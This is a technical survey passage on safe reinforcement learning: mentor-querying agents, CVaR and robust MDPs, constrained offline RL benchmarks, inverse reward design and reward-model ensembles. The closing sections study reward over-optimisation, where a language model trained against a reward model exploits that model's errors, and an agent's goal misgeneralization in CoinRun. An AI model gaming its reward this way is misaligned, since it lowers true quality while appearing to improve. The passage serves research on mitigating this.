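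If the agent asks 1,000 questions in 10 million rounds, at least 99% of the sections never contain a question. In those sections the agent can only guess, and it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 2.5 in a million, but there are nearly 5 million of them, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million. A mentor who knows the safe actions always avoids it. Asking more often doesn't help as long as the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the sections in the proof can then be made smaller. As the number of rounds grows, the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe tends to 1.

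The proof works because the mentor's policy can be any combination of choices across the sections. Real mentors may be more regular. If a doctor treats every patient whose reading exceeds some threshold, the agent can learn something about many other patients from one answer. The standard measure of this regularity is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations in which the policies under consideration allow every combination of two actions. For threshold rules it is 1, because no threshold rule treats the patient with the lower of two readings but not the patient with the higher. In the construction above it is the number of sections, which grows without limit.

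Plaut and colleagues' guarantee of vanishing regret and a vanishing rate of asking applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that satisfies either of two conditions:

- the class has a finite VC dimension, and the situations are not too concentrated in any small region;
- the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that allows an adversary to choose the situations.

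Threshold rules on a continuous reading meet the first condition but not the second.

### How the algorithm decides when to ask

The algorithm keeps a weight for each of a finite number of policies that approximate the whole class. At each step it does the following:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor whatever the situation, and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
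2. Otherwise it draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights and notes the action that this policy recommends.
3. It looks for the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If even the nearest one is too far away, it asks and records the answer. If not, it takes the action.

The agent needs both the weights, which limit how often it disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check, which limits how dangerous each disagreement can be. With the weights alone, it would make few mistakes, but one of them could be fatal.

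The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee to total reward in MDPs with traps. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the guarantee on avoiding catastrophe covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. In the proof, the payoff can therefore be the probability of moving into any given group of states. An agent that matches the mentor on all such payoffs visits nearly the same states and so collects nearly the same reward. Over T steps, the shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe (measured as a sum of payoffs instead of a product). That regret shrinks quickly enough for the average shortfall per step to approach zero as T grows.

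The agent asks many questions, though. With n dimensions, the number grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), like the bound on the total shortfall. Ignoring constant factors, the agent asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. With one dimension, it acts alone only if the mentor has chosen the same action in a recorded situation less than 0.001 away. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it must compute distances perfectly. They suggest that an initial offline dataset could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent currently learns only from the mentor's answers.

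The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor. If the mentor never pulls the lever, an agent that matches the mentor gets about 500 even when the lever is good. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can come close to the best possible reward in the long run, if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. However, that result requires finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the environment.

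### When no mentor is available

Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or runs an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about the reward the policy would have received.

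The algorithm defines a trusted region around the familiar inputs, with a radius equal to the logarithm of the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the region into small cells and runs the policy in each cell until the upper confidence bound on the reward there falls below zero. The agent is thus optimistic wherever the possible loss from a mistake is acceptable. Over a million rounds the radius is 13.8, so with L = 1 a single mistake loses at most about 14 units of reward.

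The average regret tends to zero if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. But Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every input is far from the familiar ones, because the agent has no safe place to start learning. Their model also has no real traps. Any single loss becomes negligible in a long enough run, whereas pulling a bad lever loses all the reward that the safe action would have given, however long the run. They suggest studying inescapable states in later work.

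With or without a mentor, the agent has to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar before it acts. Plaut notes in a research agenda that researchers have studied this problem widely for image classification but less for agents. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for a particularly hard version, in which the agent never interacts with the expert during training and has to decide when to hand over control in environments that differ from the training ones.

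An earlier experiment shows that such a signal can come too late. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which agents can learn to pursue something that coincides with getting the coin during training but not afterwards. Asking for help consistently improved the agent's performance, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after the agent had made a mistake. That would not help an agent that had already pulled a bad lever. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all, so those methods had little chance of detecting that the coin had moved.

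## Expected return versus catastrophe

A pessimistic agent can know exactly how dangerous an action is and still take it. Suppose that policy A returns 100 with probability 0.99 and ends in a disaster that returns 0 with probability 0.01, while policy B always returns 90. If the agent knows these figures exactly, it has no epistemic uncertainty to subtract, so A's lower confidence bound equals its mean of 99 and the agent chooses A. An agent that compares the average of the worst 1% of outcomes chooses B, because that average is 0 for A and 90 for B.

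More data can even lead a pessimist to take the risk. If the agent has to learn A's mean from n logged episodes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of 100 × √(log(20)/(2n)). If the logged returns average 99, A's lower bound passes 90 after 185 episodes. The pessimist chooses B until then because it is unsure of A's mean, after which it switches to A and accepts a 1% chance of disaster in every episode.

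### Averaging over the worst outcomes

The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average return over the worst α share of outcomes. Half of A's worst 2% of outcomes are disasters and half are successes, so its CVaR at 2% is 50. A simpler measure, the value at risk, is the highest return in that share. For A at 2% it is 100, so it does not reflect the disaster.

| Level | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Choice |
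|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99 | 90 | A |
| 20% | 95 | 90 | A |
| 5% | 80 | 90 | B |
| 1% | 0 | 90 | B |

At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean. As the level approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible return, which Heger's method maximises. Rarer disasters require a lower level. If A's disaster had a probability of 1 in 10,000, A's worst 1% would average 99 and the agent would choose A again. In this example, the agent rejects A only if the level is below ten times the probability of disaster.

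CVaR is also a worst case. Let outcome i have probability p(i) and return z(i), and let an adversary replace the probabilities with q(i). Then CVaR at level α is

the minimum of the sum over i of q(i) × z(i), where each q(i) is between 0 and p(i)/α and they add up to 1

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes this as letting the adversary raise any outcome's probability by a factor of at most 1/α. To do the most harm, the adversary raises the worst outcome's probability as far as it can, then the next worst, and so on until the raised probabilities add up to 1. Since each is multiplied by 1/α, this happens when the outcomes covered had an original total probability of α. The result is the average over those outcomes. When α is 2%, the factor is 50, so the probability of A's disaster goes from 1% to 50% and the mean falls to 50.

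Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) extend this to sequences of decisions in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. Their adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step by factors whose product along any path can be at most 1/α. They prove that the worst-case expected cost is then the CVaR of the total cost. Suppose a plant has a 10% chance of losing 1 on each of two days, independently. Its expected loss is 0.2, and its average loss in the worst 10% of cases, the CVaR at α = 0.1, is 1.1. An adversary who could multiply the probability of a loss by 10 on both days would make both losses certain, for a total of 2.

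The step-by-step version is an sa-rectangular robust MDP, so dynamic programming solves it. But Grand-Clément points out that its value can depend on when rewards arrive, not just on their total. If the plant learned both days' results at once, the figure would be 1.1 instead of 2, even though the distribution of total losses would be the same. CVaR of the total return doesn't have this defect, but its uncertainty set isn't rectangular. Chow and colleagues make it solvable by adding to the state the current risk level, which records how much of the adversary's budget remains.

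Despite this equivalence, CVaR can't replace pessimism about the model. A confidence set shrinks as data accumulate, which limits what its adversary can do. The CVaR adversary represents chance, so at the 1% level it treats A's disaster as certain however well the agent knows the probability. Like the adversary in a Kullback-Leibler set, it can't raise a probability of zero, so an agent that estimates CVaR from a log without disasters gives A a value of 100 at every level.

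A designer can combine pessimism with CVaR. Suppose the data suggest that A has a 1% chance of disaster, but 3% is also plausible. A's worst-case mean is 97, so an agent that is pessimistic only about the mean still chooses A. At the 20% level, A's CVaR is 95 if the rate is 1% but only 85 if it is 3%, so an agent that uses the worst-case CVaR chooses B.

### Limits on cost

Another approach counts harm separately from reward. A constrained MDP assigns a cost to each step, such as 1 for a collision, and the agent maximises its return subject to a limit on expected total cost. This limits only the average, so a limit of 10 per episode allows a cost of 10 in every episode, or a cost of 1,000 in 1% of episodes and none in the rest.

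A chance constraint instead limits the probability that the total cost exceeds some budget. With a budget of 10 and a tolerance of 0.5%, the policy that costs 1,000 in 1% of episodes violates the constraint. With a tolerance of 1%, the policy satisfies it, and would still do so if the cost were a million, because the constraint does not depend on how far the cost exceeds the budget.

A stricter rule forbids any violation at any step. It relies on the idea of a feasible state, one from which some policy can avoid violations forever. A room with a lit fuse that nobody can put out is infeasible even before the explosion, so this rule covers lighting the fuse, which Cohen and Hutter's theorem on precedent doesn't. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) estimate feasibility from a log. Their method,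 FOCAL, trains the policy for reward in states it estimates are feasible and for fewer violations elsewhere. It is pessimistic about both, using the lower of two reward estimates and the higher of two estimates of future violation.

They compared eight methods on 26 simulated tasks with robots and cars. BCQ-Lag adjusts a price on cost during training, and CPQ penalises unsafe or unfamiliar actions. FISOR is an earlier method that also estimates feasibility. The table gives average costs as multiples of the limit, so a figure above 1 is a violation:

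| Method | Tasks within the limit | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the data | 0 | 7.67 | 10.58 | 3.21 |
| BCQ-Lag | 1 | 12.58 | 10.63 | 7.48 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 6.96 | 7.64 | 10.26 |
| CDT | 10 | 3.65 | 2.09 | 1.45 |
| CPQ | 12 | 11.51 | 5.28 | 0.24 |
| LSPC | 15 | 1.29 | 0.32 | 1.22 |
| FISOR | 26 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 26 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

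On all 12 tasks where CPQ succeeded, its return was no higher than that of the worst episode in the data, so it mostly stayed safe by achieving nothing. FOCAL's average return was higher than FISOR's in the first two groups of tasks and about the same in MetaDrive, a driving simulator.

"Safe" in these tests means that the average cost is under the limit. In MetaDrive, where collisions and leaving the road add to the cost, the limit is 5 per episode, and FOCAL's average reached 4.7 on one task. Averages can also hide bad training runs. On the navigation task CarGoal2, FOCAL's cost averaged 0.65 over three runs with a standard deviation of 1.10, which is possible only if at least one run exceeded the limit. Keswani and colleagues say that they measure average cost, not safety in every state. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of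 test with a limit of 10, and *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a limit of 5 stringent.

### Logs without violations

All these methods learn what to avoid from violations in the log. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed the violations from the datasets for 17 tasks and trained six existing methods on the rest. None was safe on more than three tasks. FISOR was safe on none, and its average cost was almost 11 times the limit. When Keswani and colleagues trained FISOR on data that included violations, it stayed within the limit on all nine tasks that the two studies share. The two groups trained it separately, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

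The failure occurs because a learner whose logged costs are all zero has no reason to predict a cost anywhere, so it pursues reward. The log may still contain infeasible states. For example, if an operator stops a robot just before a collision, the record ends in a state with no violation, even though the robot would have crashed a moment later.

In PROCO, Xue and colleagues' remedy, a language model turns a written description of the hazard into a cost function that also counts states near the hazard as unsafe. PROCO then simulates what might happen after the logged states, using a model of the environment learned from the same log. With PROCO, FISOR was safe on 15 of the 17 tasks and its average cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60 times the limit, but its normalised return fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Adding PROCO to LSPC, however, raised the cost on the hopping robot from 2.19 to 5.86.

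PROCO shows that a learner can avoid a hazard that never occurs in its training log. But someone had to describe the hazard first, a step that Cohen and Hutter's theorem doesn't require. Xue and colleagues also kept 100 unsafe samples per task to check the cost function.

### Constraints that survive a change of environment

A policy that satisfies its constraints in training may violate them when the environment changes. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, maximise worst-case return while requiring each constraint to hold in its own worst case. They solve the problem for one kind of uncertainty set, in which at each step an adversary has a small probability β of choosing the next state. If the environment has a permanent failure state with zero reward, the adversary always chooses it, and the calculation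 becomes ordinary planning with the discount factor reduced to γ(1 − β).

They tested this on a simulated racing car with constraints on driving slowly and driving near the edge of the track. Policies trained with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.925 met more of the constraints than one trained with 0.95 when the car's power, inertia, brakes or steering changed. They report whether each constraint was met, but not the size of the violations. Their uncertainty set also adds the same chance of failure to every action, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer a well-tested action to an unfamiliar one.

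Algorithms for constrained problems often penalise violations and search for the right penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works in their setting if the agent may draw one of several policies at random before each episode. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a two-state example in which the penalty method doesn't reach the optimum when the agent randomises its actions within a single policy. Drawing whole policies has a drawback for safety, though, because an agent can meet an expected-cost limit of 10 by running a policy with a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and one with a cost of 20 in the other half.

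Chance constraints also have a robust form. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) requires the probability of exceeding the budget to stay below the tolerance for every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the nominal distribution.

A different distance gives a simple robust rule. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) allows for an error of up to r in the estimated probability of staying within budget, so its robust constraint is the ordinary one with r subtracted from the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5% and an r of 2%, the estimated probability of exceeding the budget can be at most 3%. If r is larger than the tolerance, no policy passes, so a tolerance of one in a million requires an estimate accurate to within one in a million.

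### Three million safe trials

Suppose a policy completes n independent trials without a catastrophe. If each trial had probability p of catastrophe, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3.

| Trials without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

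Keswani and colleagues ran each trained policy for 20 episodes. Even if none of those episodes ended in disaster, the policy could still have a 10% chance of disaster in each episode.

If each trial is an hour of driving, three million trials would take a fleet of 1,000 cars about four months of continuous driving. The test is also hard to pass, because a policy with a true risk of exactly one in a million would cause three catastrophes on average. A policy would need a true risk of about one in 58 million to have a 95% chance of finishing without any. If one catastrophe does occur, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and certifying the same risk takes 4.7 million trials.

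The trials must also resemble deployment and test the policy that will run, but an offline learner has records of a different policy. If the new policy always takes an action that the old one took 1% of the time, the log must contain about 300 million decisions to provide three million trials of that action. Cohen and Hutter's theorem on precedent doesn't require such a count, but it depends on the agent's prior beliefs.

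### Why not make catastrophe very expensive?

A simpler proposal is to keep maximising expected return but give catastrophe a huge negative reward. This works if the probabilities are known. When A's disaster returns −M instead of 0, A's mean is 99 − 0.01M, so the agent chooses B for any M above 900. For a one-in-a-million disaster, M has to be about 10 million.

The penalty applies only to catastrophes that the reward function covers, so a kind of harm the designer forgot to include carries no penalty, however large M is.

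The penalty also affects actions that are perfectly safe. Confidence margins grow with the range of possible returns, and a large M widens that range for every action that might conceivably cause the catastrophe. Suppose that a new action always returns 100 and the familiar alternative is known to return 90. The pessimist needs this many trials before it accepts the new action:

| Penalty M | With Hoeffding's margin | With the 3/n bound |
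|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 million | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 1.5 trillion | 3 million |

The trial counts in the 3/n column assume that the only possible returns are 100 and −M. They are far lower because the calculation uses the fact that no catastrophe occurred, but when M is 10 million, the agent still needs as many trials as it takes to certify a one-in-a-million risk.

With fewer trials, the agent rejects every rarely tried action, and rewards barely affect its choice. Under Hoeffding's margin and a penalty of 10 million, an action with 10,000 samples has a margin of about 122,000, and one with 9,000 samples has about 129,000. The agent takes the first even if it returns 50 and the second returns 100. An offline learner then mostly copies the most common action in the log. An agent with a mentor can do better by asking the mentor.

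Keeping cost separate from reward avoids part of this problem. The margins on reward stay narrow, so the agent can compare the returns of actions it already considers safe. But establishing from trials alone that an action is safe takes as many trials as before.

### Recoverable and permanent losses

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning usually want a high average return from limited data, and for many problems that is the right aim. If A's disaster is only a wasted day, A earns about 99,000 over 1,000 episodes and B earns 90,000, so choosing B gives up about 9,000 to avoid about ten wasted days. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* rejects a worst-case constraint for a similar reason, because exceeding a budget wastes resources but isn't a catastrophe. It adds that the worst observed cost is an unstable target in a finite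 sample.

Safety researchers worry mainly about losses that can't be undone. If A's disaster ends all future episodes, A earns only about 9,900 in total, because it succeeds about 99 times on average before it fails. An agent that maximised expected return over the whole run would therefore choose B without any special rule for catastrophes. The benchmarks leave out this loss because they evaluate each episode separately and reset the environment after every failure.

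The two aims conflict when the gains are large enough to outweigh ruin. If A's successes returned 1,000 each, it would earn about 99,000 before failing, more than B's 90,000. An agent that maximised expected return would choose A, even though A's chance of surviving all 1,000 episodes is about 1 in 23,000. An agent using Plaut and colleagues' objective, which multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, would choose B however large the gains were.

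Cohen and Hutter's agent can still take a known risk. If its mentor runs A every day, and the agent's models come to agree that the risk is 1% and that rewards continue after a disaster, the agent will value A at 99 and run it too. Running A more often than the mentor ever has would be a new event, so the theorem on precedent would cover it if β were high enough. But the theorem doesn't require the agent to take the risk less often than its mentor does.

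## Uncertain rewards versus uncertain dynamics

When a reward function may leave out some kinds of harm, an agent can treat it as uncertain and plan for the worst plausible one. This is easier to compute than planning for uncertain transitions. It is harder to decide how low a reward could plausibly be, because the usual evidence about what people want doesn't determine that.

### Why reward errors add up and transition errors compound

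When the transition probabilities are known, a policy's value is

V(π, R) = the sum over s and a of d(s, a) × R(s, a)

where d(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, counting a visit t steps away as γᵗ of a visit. These discounted visits depend on the policy and the transitions, but not on the rewards. With γ = 0.9 they always add up to 10. The machine with a 5% breakdown rate, when driven hard, spends 6.9 of them running and 3.1 broken, so a reward of 2 per running step gives the familiar 13.8.

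Value is therefore linear in the rewards, a property that Grand-Clément uses throughout his treatment of uncertain rewards. If hard driving earns 0.1 less per step than the designer thought, its value is 0.69 lower, and if it earns 0.2 less, the drop is exactly twice as large.

A transition error changes the visits themselves. Raising the breakdown rate from 5% to 10% lowers the value of hard driving by 3.3, and raising it from 10% to 15% lowers it by a further 2.0. The damage also grows faster with the length of the task. Suppose an agent expects to earn 1 per step forever:

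| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10 | 100 |
| Loss if the true reward is 0.99 per step | 0.1 | 1 |
| Loss if each step has a 1% chance of permanent failure | 0.8 | 49.7 |

A small transition error in one state can have unpredictable effects in others, which Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) call a butterfly effect in *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*.

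### The worst case over a ball of rewards

Let R₀ be the designer's best estimate of the rewards and e(s, a) the error in the estimate for each state-action pair. Suppose the designer is confident only that the squared errors sum to at most α² over all pairs. The plausible reward functions then form a ball of radius α around R₀. This set isn't rectangular, because a larger error in one state leaves less room for errors elsewhere.

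The errors change the policy's value by the sum of d(s, a) × e(s, a). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most harmful choice within the ball lowers each reward in proportion to how often the policy collects it:

e(s, a) = −α × d(s, a) / ‖d‖

where ‖d‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared visits. Putting this back into the sum gives

worst-case value = nominal value − α × ‖d‖

The penalty is large when the policy spends all its time in a few places and small when it spreads its visits out. Gadot and colleagues prove the formula for a whole family of ways to measure the size of the error, and the choice matters. Suppose a delivery robot makes 10 discounted trips and can take either of two routes:

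| Limit on the errors | Penalty, one route only | Penalty, routes used equally |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward is off by at most α | 10α | 10α |
| Squared errors add up to at most α² | 10α | 7.1α |
| Absolute errors add up to at most α | 10α | 5α |

In the first row, every policy loses the same amount, so pessimism doesn't change the robot's decisions. In the other rows, pessimism makes the robot vary its route. If one route earns 1 per trip and the other 0.95, a robot that plans for the second row with α = 0.5 values the better route alone at 10 − 5 = 5 and an equal mixture at 9.75 − 3.5 = 6.2.

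Penalties like this are common in reinforcement learning, where they are called regularisation, and developers often add them for other reasons, such as making a policy less predictable. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that planning with uncertain rewards is equivalent to planning with a regulariser, and that policy iteration, a standard algorithm, then converges as fast as it does in an ordinary MDP. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) shows, conversely, that a regularised policy is the best response to a worst-case reward. A developer who adds a regulariser therefore protects the agent against some set of reward errors, even if no one has worked out which errors those are.

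Gadot and colleagues compared their ball with an s-rectangular set in a small problem with correlated reward errors, testing each policy on 1,000 draws of the rewards. The policy trained on the ball did better in the worst 5% of draws and depended less on the choice of α. They also added a penalised zone to two simulated control tasks and changed its size after training. When the change was large, their method beat both a standard algorithm and one trained on varied rewards.

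Spreading visits out is not the same as being careful, though. A robot with an unfamiliar second route would use it half the time just to avoid depending on the first. For caution, the allowance for error has to be larger where there are fewer data. One way is to weight each squared error by the number of samples n(s, a), which changes the penalty to

α × √( the sum over s and a of d(s, a)² / n(s, a) )

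With 400 logged trips on the first route and 4 on the second, this comes to 0.5α for the first route alone and 2.5α for the equal mixture, so the robot now has a reason to stay on the route it knows.

### Which sets of rewards stay tractable

Because value is linear in the rewards, a planner can choose the visits d directly and work out the policy afterwards. The transitions restrict d only through linear equations. If the designer lists several plausible reward functions, the planner looks for the largest number t such that some possible d earns at least t under all of them. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Grand-Clément shows that the approach also works for sets of reward functions with flat faces and for many other convex sets, and the sets don't have to be rectangular. When the transitions are uncertain instead, the general problem is NP-hard.

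The planner has to work with how often a policy visits each state, because the robust Bellman equation is still wrong for a non-rectangular set. Gadot and colleagues prove that the equation instead gives the answer for the smallest s-rectangular set containing the designer's set, and that answer may be far too cautious. With a non-rectangular set, the best policy can also depend on where the agent starts, as one of Grand-Clément's examples shows.

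An agent that sees its rewards while it acts can use them to work out which reward function is true. As in the earlier example with two possible transition models, this can improve its worst case if the uncertainty set isn't convex, but Grand-Clément shows that doing so gives no advantage if the set is convex.

If rewards and transitions are both uncertain, the standard solution again needs rectangularity. Convexity can also fail, because an action's expected reward is a sum of each outcome's probability times its reward. If an outcome's probability and reward rise together from 0 to 1, their product at the halfway point is 0.25 rather than 0.5.

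### Comparisons need a reference point

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on such comparisons and then train a language model to earn a high reward from it. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that

probability that a person prefers x to y = 1 / ( 1 + exp( r(y) − r(x) ) )

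The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 73% for rewards of 3 and 2, and also for rewards of −97 and −98. The comparisons therefore put no lower limit on any single answer's reward, so an agent that looks for the worst reward consistent with them finds that every answer could be arbitrarily bad. The agent can still consider how much worse an answer could be than a fixed reference answer.

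Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, build such a reference into a pessimistic algorithm. They assume that the reward is θ·φ, where φ is a known list of features of the answer and the prompt, and θ is a list of unknown weights. The algorithm finds the θ that makes the observed comparisons most likely and forms a confidence set around it, which is wider in directions that the comparisons say less about. It then scores each policy by the lowest value over this set of

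θ · (the policy's average features − v)

where v is the reference vector, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

Their example has two answers, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so comparing the answers reveals the second weight and nothing about the first. Suppose the estimate is that answer 1 is better by 0.5. The algorithm adds a small constant λ to the information in every direction, to avoid dividing by zero, and multiplies all penalties by a confidence factor. Take λ to be 0.0001 and the factor to be 0.8:

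| | Penalty without a reference | Score relative to answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 80.004 | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 |
| Answer 2 | 80.000 | 0 |

Without a reference, both answers get an enormous penalty for the weight they share. The penalties almost cancel, so the learner picks answer 1 as though its estimated advantage were certain. With answer 2 as the reference, the shared weight drops out, and the learner picks answer 2 because it can't rule out that answer 1 is worse.

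Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. A learner with weak evidence then tends to fall back on common answers, much as the safe-improvement methods fall back on their baseline. Petrik and colleagues' robust regret also has a reference built in, since a constant added to every reward cancels when they subtract the baseline's value within each model. (It cancels only if both policies run for equally long. In a task that can end early, a constant bonus per step favours the policy that keeps going.)

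The guarantee resembles the one for pessimistic value iteration. With n comparisons, the loss shrinks as 1/√n, provided the comparisons cover the difference between the best policy's features and the reference. Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four actions in which a learner that maximises the most likely reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has, while the pessimistic learner's loss still shrinks as 1/√n. The constants can be large. Raising the limit on the size of the rewards from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons the bound requires by about 870, because people nearly always agree about very unequal answers, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap.

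### A lava tile the designer never thought of

A hand-written reward function is also only partial evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who expects her robot to meet grass and dirt. Her reward function rewards reaching a target quickly and penalises driving on grass. After deployment, the robot meets lava and drives into it because the reward function doesn't penalise lava.

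Their remedy is to treat the written reward as an observation about the intended one. They assume that the designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If the intended rewards have weights w, the probability that she writes a particular reward function is proportional to

exp( β × w · (average features of the behaviour it produces in training) )

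where β reflects how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a belief about w. Since the training environment contains no lava, the weight on lava has no effect on the result, and the robot's belief about it stays where it started. Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* describes the robot as considering lava-avoiding, lava-indifferent and lava-seeking rewards equally likely.

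That belief alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose that the target is worth 20 and each step costs 1. The short path takes 6 steps and crosses two lava tiles, while the detour takes 10 steps:

| Reward per lava tile | Short path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6 | 10 |
| 0 | 14 | 10 |
| +10 | 34 | 10 |
| Average | 14 | 10 |
| Worst case | −6 | 10 |

A robot that maximises its average value takes the short path, as it would if it were certain that lava is harmless. As *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) points out, maximising expected reward under such a belief is the same as planning with the average reward function, which disregards the uncertainty. This equivalence again follows from linearity, and it doesn't hold for uncertain transitions. If the machine's breakdown rate is equally likely to be 0 or 20%, hard driving is worth 13.6 on average, compared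 with 10.5 at the average rate of 10%.

To avoid the lava, the robot also needs risk-averse planning, such as choosing the path with the best worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several versions. The planner can take the worst reward separately in each state, use one worst reward function for the whole path, or compare each state's reward with that of some baseline features. The comparison is useful because, as in preference learning, the evidence doesn't fix an absolute level of reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot's belief doesn't change if all the features in the training environment shift by the same amount.

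"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method with risk-averse planning in grid worlds. In the easier ones, the robot had a feature that identified lava. In the harder ones it had only raw observations, and it still avoided the lava. Another test used two sensors that always agreed during training but disagreed afterwards. The written reward relied on only one sensor, so a robot that followed it literally went to a cell that this sensor read as the target and the other read as grass. The risk-averse robot went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

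The method assumes that the reward the designer wrote works well in its intended environment. It also shares a drawback with Cohen and Hutter's agent: it treats an unseen tile of smooth road and an unseen tile of lava as equally suspect.

### Ensembles of reward models

When developers train a language model against a learned reward model, people's ratings of its answers often rise at first and then fall, even as the predicted reward keeps rising. This effect, called over-optimisation, is another example of the optimizer's curse, because training favours answers that the reward model overrates.

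Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to reduce it by training five reward models and combining their scores. As with ensembles of Q-networks, one rule takes the lowest score and another subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean, in this case a multiple of the variance. The last column below uses a multiple of 0.5:

| Answer | True reward | Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance penalty |
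|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2.5 | 2.5 from all | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Z | 2 | 6 from all | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Between X and Y, choosing by the mean gives X because of one faulty model, while both pessimistic rules correctly give Y. None of the rules detects the error in Z, because all five models make it.

Human raters would have been expensive, so Coste and colleagues followed an earlier design by Gao and co-authors and used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgements on 46,000 prompts. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree roughly that often.

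They tested two ways of optimising against the scores. One was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers, with n up to 12,500, and keeps the one with the highest score. With this method, both pessimistic rules eliminated over-optimisation. With clean labels, the final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and with noisy labels it was about 75% higher. Using the plain mean still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

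The other method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), retrains the language model in many small steps. With PPO, the pessimistic rules alone reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small Kullback-Leibler penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which lowered performance significantly.

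Some over-optimisation probably remained because the five models were so similar. They started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same data, including the same wrong labels, and differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and in the order of the data. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites a finding by Eisenstein and co-authors that ensembles work better when each member is pretrained separately from a different random seed, which takes a lot of computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) objects that even fine-tuning several complete models takes extra memory and computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reduces both by giving all the members one shared network with a separate final layer each, but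 Eisenstein and co-authors' result suggests that this makes shared errors more likely.

The members of an ensemble must also score answers relative to a common reference point. If one of five members scores every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others, the lowest score always comes from that member and the other four have no influence.

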